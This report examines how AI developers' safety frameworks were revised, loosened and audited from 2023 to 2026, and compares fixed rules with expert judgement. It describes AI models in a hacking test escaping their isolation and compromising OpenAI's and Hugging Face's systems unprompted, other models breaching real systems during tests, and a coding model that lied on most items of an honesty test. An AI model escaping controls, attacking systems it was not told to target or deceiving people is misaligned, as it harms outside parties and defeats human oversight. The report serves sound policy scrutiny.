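A large body of psychological research suggests that a fixed score is often a better method than expert judgement. The argument so far rests on the assumption that expert judgement is better and that the fixed score is only safer to use.

In 1928, the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by a sociologist named Burgess. He made a list of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

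The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book and found that the formula had equalled or beaten the expert in essentially all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 of them and experts in eight, while the other 64 were roughly ties. A clear win meant a gap about as large as the difference between being right 60% of the time and 50%. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and more experience barely helped them.

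Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than expert judgement. The advantage may be larger in hiring, where Kuncel and colleagues (2013; abstract on Decision Science News) found that combining information about candidates by formula improved predictions of job performance by more than 50% over expert judgement. An auditor therefore has good evidence for trusting a fixed rule more than a panel's overall impression.

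Another reason to be wary of judgement that nobody can explain is that developers have a strong interest in concluding that the models they want to release are safe. Their experts may reach that conclusion by lowering their standards without noticing. Anthropic's staff, for example, were judging their own employer's model. If a limit is set in advance, it is at least obvious when someone moves it. Having to explain a method to a sceptical outsider is a useful discipline, and some methods that fail this test should be dropped.

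But this research supports fixed rules only for combining facts that somebody has already gathered, which was Meehl's question, and red-teaming is mainly a way of gathering facts. The research would favour having the virologists rate the model on agreed points and then adding up the ratings by a fixed rule, instead of asking for their overall impression. Grove and colleagues also found that experts did relatively worse when they had interviews to go on, so a memorable conversation with the model might mislead the virologists too. None of this implies that asking 300 fixed questions would reveal as much as the virologists would find.

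A formula also has to be checked against outcomes. Burgess could find out which of his 3,000 offenders had failed on parole, but nobody has a similar record of which AI models led to biological attacks. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, list bioterrorism among the events that are hard to model because cases are few and difficult to classify. Even for such events, they don't recommend relying on unaided expert judgement. In forecasting tournaments run for American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, their team won every year by training volunteers, having them work in groups and combining their forecasts with an algorithm. Training alone made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate.

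The auditor's preference for a fixed score is easiest to justify where results are plentiful and come back quickly. A developer can try thousands of known jailbreaks on an output filter and count how many get through, and an expert's impression that the filter is strong adds little to that count. The case for relying on the virologists is strongest when a model can do something new and no past results show what a score means. Fixed rules can still specify when the developer must consult them and how to combine their ratings, but someone who knows virology has to decide what to try.

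## How often have frameworks been loosened instead?

Between April 2025 and the summer of 2026, critics accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI of weakening their safety frameworks or failing to follow them. Few outsiders had audited these frameworks, so the record mostly shows how developers treat public promises that nobody checks closely. The record is also hard to interpret because a single revision often relaxes some rules and tightens others.

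### OpenAI's April 2025 framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and let OpenAI release a model at the High level once safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI explained that the levels it dropped had played no practical part in its work under the framework.

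The old "medium" limit and the new "High" limit measure different things, so the change may be a smaller retreat than it sounds. Under the old plan, OpenAI would repeat its tests after adding safeguards and rate the risk that remained. The new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards. If a model could help a novice make a weapon but nearly always refused, OpenAI might have rated it medium under the old framework and High under the new one. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the old approach "deeply confused", because a jailbreak may still work on a model that refuses direct requests.

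OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It argued that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for tracking a risk, which require that the risk could plausibly cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and watch for misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

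Another new clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, saw the clause as the start of a race to the bottom. The forum post was favorable, partly because the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

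The conditions would slow such a race but might not stop it. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 61% and still have the stronger filters. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

OpenAI also weakened two promises from its first framework. It had promised to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse, and to have independent third parties audit the test results. The new version has no general requirement to test fine-tuned models, and OpenAI seeks outside evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants it. According to the forum post, OpenAI had ignored both promises, and the new wording on outside review was "weaker but more honest". A compliance review of the first framework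 would probably have caught both lapses before OpenAI rewrote it.

The same revision made other rules stricter. It added safeguards against misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, whereas the first framework had only one sentence on alignment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was happy overall to see an update.

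### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard is designed to stop people stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard no longer had to stop, for example, a skilled engineer from stealing the weights for money. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under ASL-3.

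Anthropic did not explain in its public note why it had made the revision, though it referred readers to the changelog for details. Critics asked what had prompted the change, how many employees the exclusion covered, and why Anthropic believed it had kept to its policy.

The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. If a company releases a model every ten weeks, only about one date in nine falls within the eight days before a release. But the reason could be innocent, because staff preparing to apply a standard for the first time are likely to find parts that they cannot meet or that they worded badly. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic applied the standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it. The company therefore narrowed the standard at about the same time as it chose to apply it early.

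### The study behind the July 2026 headlines

In July 2026, news outlets reported that the leading AI companies had backed away from their safety commitments (for example, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The study WBUR covered was the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

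The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every area.

The summary states that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger limit, but the detailed findings attribute the complaints about the last three to a single reviewer. They also cite a single reviewer for the judgement that Anthropic's retreat, in its February 2026 rewrite, had undermined frameworks across the industry. The four companies are the institute's only count of loosened commitments. It did not count how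 many revisions weakened or strengthened a framework, and its method includes no rule for telling the difference.

Not all the changes were recent. The reviewer's example for OpenAI, the clause about rivals, was already more than a year old. The grades help little here because they measure how good a framework is, not whether it has become stricter or looser. Anthropic's framework got the highest grade, a B−, despite the criticism of its retreat.

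Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalised companies that let customers download and modify their models. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. The study is good evidence that well-informed critics saw a retreat, but it can't show how common loosening is.

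### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. A reviewer complained that the company had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions, leaving no clear commitment to pause. Under the current text, Google releases a model to the public only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable, which could still stop a dangerous release. The update also broadened the framework, adding material on manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company.

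The institute quotes no explanation from Google for the change. When an earlier study criticised AI companies' safety practices, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The American Bazaar. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" to the same study, in what seemed to be an automated message.

Meta published its Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026, nine months after the last version of its Frontier AI Framework. The same reviewer judged that Meta had also backslid on pausing. The Future of Life Institute also reports criticism that the framework narrows which risks count and does not disclose its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But Meta now sets numerical limits for some hacking tests, covers the loss of human control, and promises a report with each major release. It rose from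 sixth place to fourth in the Index, so the panel evidently did not think it had become less careful overall.

xAI improved its framework but soon made an exception to it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the first draft, from February 2025, as mostly placeholders. xAI published the full version that August, six months after its own deadline. It included an unusually clear rule that xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%.

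xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. The framework also leaves xAI a more general way out, since it allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies.

### How to classify a revision

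A revision can make some rules in a framework stricter and others laxer, so it is better to classify individual rules than whole frameworks. The first step is to check whether the new wording allows the developer to do anything that the old wording prohibited. If it doesn't, the rule has not been loosened. For example, deleting the label "low" from OpenAI's framework did not allow the company to do anything new.

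If the developer has gained some freedom, the next step is to find out whether the risk behind the old rule has fallen or another safeguard now deals with it. The developer should have evidence for this, such as test results or the opinion of an outside expert who has seen them. A company may want to drop a rule because its rivals don't have one, but that isn't evidence that the danger has passed.

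A revision's timing matters most if the old rule would have delayed or restricted the next release, but even then it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose 30% of all revisions are loosenings, and half of loosenings and a quarter of other revisions come in the month before a release. A revision made in that month then has a 46% chance of being a loosening (0.15 / 0.325). That justifies a close look, but the revision is still slightly more likely not to be a loosening.

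OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is hard to classify. The change clearly loosened the requirements, because OpenAI no longer had to test for persuasion before a release, and a bad result could no longer block one under the framework. But OpenAI argued that this kind of harm did not belong in the framework and that other measures would deal with it, not that models had become less persuasive.

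There is a reasonable case for that view. An AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, and if the old test revealed little, dropping it did little harm. The forum post also endorsed the removal. But the EU's Code of Practice now lists harmful manipulation among the four risks its signatories must always consider, and Google DeepMind has added it to its own framework. The EU and Google DeepMind evidently think a safety framework can cover it.

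The timing of the removal is weak evidence. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same week without a safety report, but none of the critics whom Goldman and Kahn quoted claimed that a persuasion result was holding up a release. The removal was probably a loosening, though a minor one if the old test was poor. OpenAI could strengthen its case by showing that its monitoring after release catches manipulation that the test would have missed.

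The other changes are easier to classify:

| Change | New freedom for the developer | What might offset it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: clause on rivals | Lower safeguards after a rival's release | Conditions that OpenAI itself judges | A loosening if OpenAI uses it without a real fall in the risk it adds |
| OpenAI: optional outside review | Release a model without an outside audit of the tests | Nothing, but OpenAI had reportedly ignored the old promise | A loosening on paper, with little change in practice |
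| Anthropic: insiders | Meet ASL-3 without protection against skilled insiders | Early use of the standard | A loosening, though a narrow one |
| Google DeepMind and Meta: pauses | Continue where earlier versions promised a pause | Internal approval of releases, wider coverage of other risks | Probably loosenings |
| xAI: coding models | Release a model that fails the honesty limit | Nothing specific | A loosening without any edit |

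Applying ASL-3 early does not offset excluding insiders from the standard, because the narrower standard would also apply to later models that definitely needed ASL-3.

### How loosening can pass unnoticed

A promise can disappear when a company revises its policy. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the level of protection after ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force when Anthropic released Opus 4 did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic's defenders added that the policy did specify the next capability thresholds and that the company had tested Opus 4 against them. But those thresholds determine only when a model needs more protection, while an AI Safety Level also includes the protection itself.

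A changelog helps readers find where a framework was loosened only if it lists what the company removed as well as what it added. Without such a list, a reader has to compare two long documents sentence by sentence, and may not have kept the older version.

Comparing versions of a framework won't show when a company has reinterpreted a rule without editing it, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI did for its coding model. Google may have done something similar in February 2026. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". An updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations.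 A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

The Midas Project found the OpenAI, Google and xAI cases through Watchtower, its public tracker of when companies change or violate their safety policies. Few organisations do this work, and some have stopped or slowed down. The Future of Life Institute lists two tracking projects by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that had not been updated since September 2025.

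Trackers are also better at catching developers whose rules are precise. For example, anyone could see that 71.9% was over xAI's limit of 50%. A developer with vague rules may therefore have a cleaner public record, even if it behaves worse.

Loosening is easiest to miss when the framework stays the same but the tests become easier for the company to pass, for example because the model gets fewer attempts at each question. No tracker could find such a change by reading frameworks, and California's duty to justify material modifications would probably not apply. System cards reveal some of these changes, but only if the company describes its tests fully. None of the complaints above is about this kind of loosening, perhaps because it rarely happens or because outsiders cannot see it. An auditor with access to the current and past tests could check whether it happens.

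### Does frequent revision rule out ossification?

Developers have been able to change their frameworks. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, the current frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were all less than two months old. xAI's was nine months old, and OpenAI's was nearly 14 months old, though OpenAI announced a rewrite that August. These revisions are good evidence that publishing a framework does not prevent a company from changing it, but much weaker evidence about what audits would do, because they came before regular audits began.

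A new version of a framework doesn't necessarily bring better tests either. The disputed changes concerned pauses, rivals, the risks a framework covers and the attackers it guards against. A company can rewrite all of those and keep using the same outdated biology questions. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, the coding test with leaked answers, while Anthropic kept reporting it, even though the dates of their frameworks alone would suggest that OpenAI's tests were more outdated.

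## What do the 2026 rewrites at Anthropic and OpenAI show?

Anthropic and OpenAI both decided in 2026 that their main safety frameworks no longer suited the models they were building. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and the person who led the rewrite has described in detail how the old version hindered safety work. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, a month after its models hacked another company during a test. Neither framework was under regular outside audit, so the two cases are mainly evidence of how public promises and neglect can keep safety procedures from being updated.

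### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic has revised its policy often, though most of the revisions were small.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Fixed safety levels, with a pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible rules on testing, and a wider escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new weapons threshold, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
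| 2.2 | May 2025 | Less protection required against theft by insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| Four later versions | By July 2026 | Clearer wording and some reworded thresholds |

Version 2.0 followed Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy. Besides the replaced autonomy tasks, the company disclosed two lapses. Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and Anthropic said they had used the extra time to improve the tests. In some tests, staff might have got slightly better results from the model with standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

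Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better. It stopped naming tests in advance and allowed six months, rather than three, to pass before improvements to a model required a full new round of testing. The three-month rule had made testing worse by pushing teams to test often at the expense of thorough testing and better methods, and Anthropic took 13 months to replace it.

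The rules were not to blame for every lapse, though. Missing a deadline by three days to improve a test does little harm, but a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability can make the model look safer than it is. A reviewer would have been right to object to such a test under any version of the policy.

Version 2.0 also made it easier for Anthropic to avoid a pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 let it do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers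 went on thinking that the promise to pause was binding. That promise, the policy's best known, had therefore lost much of its force 16 months before version 3.0 dropped it.

### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Anthropic had publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this promise and moved the strongest security standard, which would protect a model's weights from theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will promote those recommendations but does not promise to follow them on its own.

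The rewrite also merged the two thresholds for AI research. The lower one had been a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold uses the measure Anthropic already had for the higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic had promised to explain, when a model reached the lower threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It no longer promises this. The old rule does not seem to have been holding up a release, though the timing looks suspicious. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the limits of Anthropic's AI research tests in the same month as the rewrite, but Anthropic was already treating the model as if it had crossed the lower threshold.

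Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and all mention of cyber operations, without giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy, only an ability that Anthropic was assessing. Still, removing them soon looked awkward, because after OpenAI disclosed its July incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Version 3.0 did add a category for sabotage by AI models, but it covers interference with the training or use of later systems, not break-ins at other companies.

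In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. Its Risk Reports cover some models that only its own staff use, and explain why it decided to go ahead with development and release. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the coming months and years, such as finding more weaknesses in its systems than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress towards them. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

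Anthropic changed what it would do next but did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Under the old policy, it started from a high standard and could lower it if rivals did not follow. Now it starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the new approach and none had a clear lead, each could wait for another to move first.

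### How a promise can distort safety work

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, had worked with METR in 2023 on the original idea of such policies. He wanted them to make companies prepare safeguards faster. A company that has publicly promised a safeguard before a certain kind of model arrives will work hard to have it ready, because failure would be embarrassing. This works even if the promise can be broken. Karnofsky also hoped that laws could later require practices that companies had already tried. He never counted on a company pausing for long while its rivals carried on.

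Karnofsky thinks the policy succeeded in improving Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic needed filters that could stop people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers built the filters, but many other departments had to keep them running as the product changed, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who should be exempt. Staff with other priorities might have neglected this work if it had not been an official goal. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

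The results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its models' weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that more ordinary security work, which protects against many threats, got too little attention. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against even skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. This disagreement makes an innocent explanation for the May 2025 revision more plausible, although the revision settled it in favour of the easier standard.

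Karnofsky's more serious complaint is that the next level of safeguards seemed out of reach, so it no longer motivated people to work faster. Leaders at Anthropic saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. The company would then need protection against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to build it in time without pausing or drastically slowing development. People could gamble on unlikely breakthroughs, or make small improvements and hope that the threshold was further away than it looked.

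The same rule put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, the policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. The evidence was often unclear, so they could conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure himself. This differs from choosing a defensible method to satisfy a reviewer, because the assessors had a reason to reach a particular answer whichever method they used.

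Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and Anthropic published it a year later. He had thought of the 2023 policy as a first attempt that the company would keep improving, but many people treated its commitments as untouchable and any retreat from them as dishonourable. He wants people to examine whether a change is good, and he fears that a company afraid to admit mistakes will keep policies that don't work.

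Anthropic published two smaller revisions during that year, so the policy could still be changed. The board had to approve those revisions too, so its approval requirement doesn't explain the delay. Agreeing on a large and controversial retreat was evidently much harder than making a small edit. Some of that difficulty was useful, because a company should not be able to quickly abandon a promise to pause. Karnofsky also wants future changes to meet some resistance, but less than he met this time.

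Karnofsky reports one kind of resistance to change that worked well. When Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it wrote a report explaining why it believed they met the standard. Staff have since discussed many changes to the filters and to the list of exempt customers, and colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update of the report. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't rule out any particular change.

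This is the closest available evidence of how an audit might work from day to day, because the report gives staff a baseline and they must explain any departures from it in the update. In terms of the model c + fL, a clear improvement takes a paragraph to explain, whereas a weaker filter is embarrassing to explain. But the evidence is one participant's impression. Nobody has counted how many changes staff avoided because they would have had to explain them, or checked whether some of those changes would have been improvements.

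### Objections to the rewrite

Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Karnofsky argues that the old policy always allowed for revision and had an escape clause, but concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. According to Williams and Freund, others say the promise was stronger than the company now suggests. The footnote supports Karnofsky on the literal meaning. But a company gains trust from what people take its promises to mean, and Anthropic did not correct the misunderstanding while it benefited from it.

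The two sides also disagree about what a pause would achieve. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments or rivals to act, whereas a report that admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic would probably have to pause long before it could prove the danger to anyone else. After turning on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic spent more than nine months looking for evidence and still could not show that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence might look alarmist, and its rivals could recruit its staff and investors. He accepts that a pause could be right in some circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can specify them in advance.

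Some critics asked why Anthropic could not have published its new reports and kept its old promise to pause. Karnofsky answers that staff need one plan. Under the old policy, they were meant to work towards whatever would make the risk very low, whereas the roadmap sets ambitious but achievable goals. That is a good reason not to keep two lists of goals, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause. Karnofsky also says the old thresholds would have distorted the reports, because Anthropic would always have had to argue that it was on the right side of them.

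The new policy also leaves room for carelessness because, as Karnofsky admits, nothing in it forces a Risk Report or a roadmap to be good. He expects companies to compete over the quality of these documents once people can compare them, and he relies on employees who take the risks seriously. Williams and Freund wanted firmer promises that would be only a small burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. They object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact.

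Williams and Freund ended up viewing Anthropic's rewrite more favourably than they had at first. They thought the company was unlikely to pause anyway, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. But Williams and Freund worry that other developers will copy the retreat and not the reports. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it says that companies cannot solve the problem alone. One reader of Karnofsky's account had expected the company to weaken its promises, and was saddened mainly by Karnofsky's apparent refusal to take responsibility for the lack of regulation.

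### Rigid rules and unwanted promises

Karnofsky's complaints cover two problems, and only the first is ossification. A rule can be so rigid that staff follow it even though they know a better way to get the same protection. A company may also decide that the protection itself is too burdensome.

One way to tell the two cases apart is by what the company would do with the effort it saved by dropping the rule. If staff would use it for better tests or broader security, the rule was probably too rigid. If the company would use it to keep building and selling models it would otherwise have had to hold back, it had stopped wanting to keep the promise.

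| Old rule | Problem | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Test after three months of improvements | Teams had too little time to improve their tests | Rigidity |
| Use the autonomy tasks named in the policy | Better tasks broke the letter of the policy | Rigidity |
| Protect model weights to a set standard | Broader security may have suffered | Partly rigidity |
| Be ready to stop thieves backed by states | Anthropic saw no way to do it in time without slowing down | An unwanted promise |
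| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Rivals would continue | An unwanted promise |

Anthropic had fixed the two clearest cases of rigidity by October 2024. The most important changes in version 3.0 mostly do not fix rigidity, so the rewrite is weaker evidence of ossification than Karnofsky's account suggests. He and the company would call this distinction unfair, because they believe Anthropic reduces risk by staying among the leading developers, and that a pause would therefore sacrifice safety work too. Whether they are right depends on what less careful rivals would do with the lead and how much Anthropic's research helps, which a review of its procedures could not settle.

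The pressure on assessors is harder to classify. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten models are borderline and that assessors under no pressure would judge that five had crossed a threshold. If crossing it means a pause, as it did under the old policy, assessors under pressure might disclose only two, so two models would be stopped and the danger of the other three would stay hidden. If crossing it means only a frank report, the assessors might disclose all five, but the company could release every one of them.

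The frank reports make people safer only if somebody acts on them. The new policy would do more good than the old one if governments or the company's own board then insisted on better safeguards for four of the five models, and less if nobody reacted. Anthropic could also have kept the pause and let outsiders judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Outsiders free of the pressure would stop all five models. This would fix the distorted assessments without loosening the promise, but Karnofsky would still object that stopping the models does little good while rivals continue. His objection to the pause therefore doesn't depend on the distortion, which is the part of his case that concerns procedure.

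### OpenAI's announcement in August 2026

Two events led OpenAI to change its framework. In July, it was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down so that they could show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

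A different model, Astra, caused the other alarm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

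In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other systems, and it wanted more evidence during training that models were behaving as intended. It had also extended automated monitoring to many more training runs and tests, which added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

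OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios called this a rewrite and reported that most of the document dated back to 2023. The April 2025 version was only 16 months old, so Axios's report makes the framework sound older than it was. But at the pace METR has measured, the length of software tasks that models can complete grows more than tenfold in 16 months. On 28 May, OpenAI called the framework the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks, and less than 12 weeks later it announced that it needed to go further.

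### Why the framework fell behind

OpenAI's framework worked in the case of Astra. The company had defined in advance what a Critical model could do, and the framework required it to have adequate safeguards while developing such a model, whether or not it planned to release it. OpenAI tightened security as soon as it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

It offered less protection against what happened in July. The models that escaped had not triggered the general requirement for safeguards during development, because the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level was Astra, which was not involved. The framework also had a rule about misaligned models in large-scale internal use, but OpenAI had read that rule narrowly in its dispute with the Midas Project.

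The incident also exposed an old assumption that a developer can turn off a model's safeguards for a test with little risk to anyone outside the company. That was true in 2023, when people mostly used models through a chat window, but the test itself is dangerous when the model can run code and attack computers. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, so the danger came from the conditions of the test.

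OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, mainly the internal use of its best models and their largest training runs. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company having underestimated the model. This is neglect or misjudgement rather than ossification. There is no sign that staff had proposed wider monitoring and given up because the framework was too hard to change. The cost of the extra computing may have discouraged OpenAI from monitoring everything earlier, but that would have been an ordinary budget decision.

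People outside OpenAI had noticed weaknesses in the framework much earlier, but nobody was responsible for making the company respond to their criticism. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the April 2025 version as clearer than its predecessor but raised concerns about its thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. It also noted that the framework mostly did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

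It is unclear whether OpenAI also had too few people maintaining the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the incident, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Has a new framework appeared?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, three and a half months after the announcement. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and judged, under the existing framework, that its safeguards were good enough for release.

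OpenAI has since published parts of what a new framework might contain. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to be safety cases as rigorous as those in other dangerous industries. It said it was working on a framework to "codify these practices". On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from research through internal use to public release.

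Three and a half months is not long for such a rewrite, given that Anthropic's took a year. OpenAI also changed what staff did before the new document was ready, so its practice did diverge from its paperwork, but in the opposite way to the one Power feared.

The delay still makes OpenAI harder to check. A requirement described in a blog post may be as strict as one in the framework, but it has no version number or changelog, so OpenAI could relax its monitoring rules next spring and nobody could point to an edited sentence. An auditor hired in December would have to choose between an April 2025 framework that OpenAI considers insufficient and newer practices that it has not yet brought together.

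The law does little to speed up the rewrite. OpenAI complies with California's law through a separate governance framework, which is also its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. The July breach appears to be grounds for the early reassessment that the Code requires, but OpenAI's August statement was about the Preparedness Framework and did not mention the governance framework.

### What outsiders had checked

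Anthropic had already promised a yearly compliance review before version 3.0 of its policy, but it does not appear to have published the results of any such review. The company found the flaws that led to version 2.0 through its own review, and staff who worked with the policy every day found most of those that led to version 3.0.

When Anthropic published version 3.0, it had tried outside review of its reasoning about risk only in a partial pilot that covered one of its four main threats. Karnofsky explains that such a review gives an outsider access to secrets and the credibility to criticise the company in public. If the criticism is unreasonable, Anthropic can hardly defend itself without revealing those secrets. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them.

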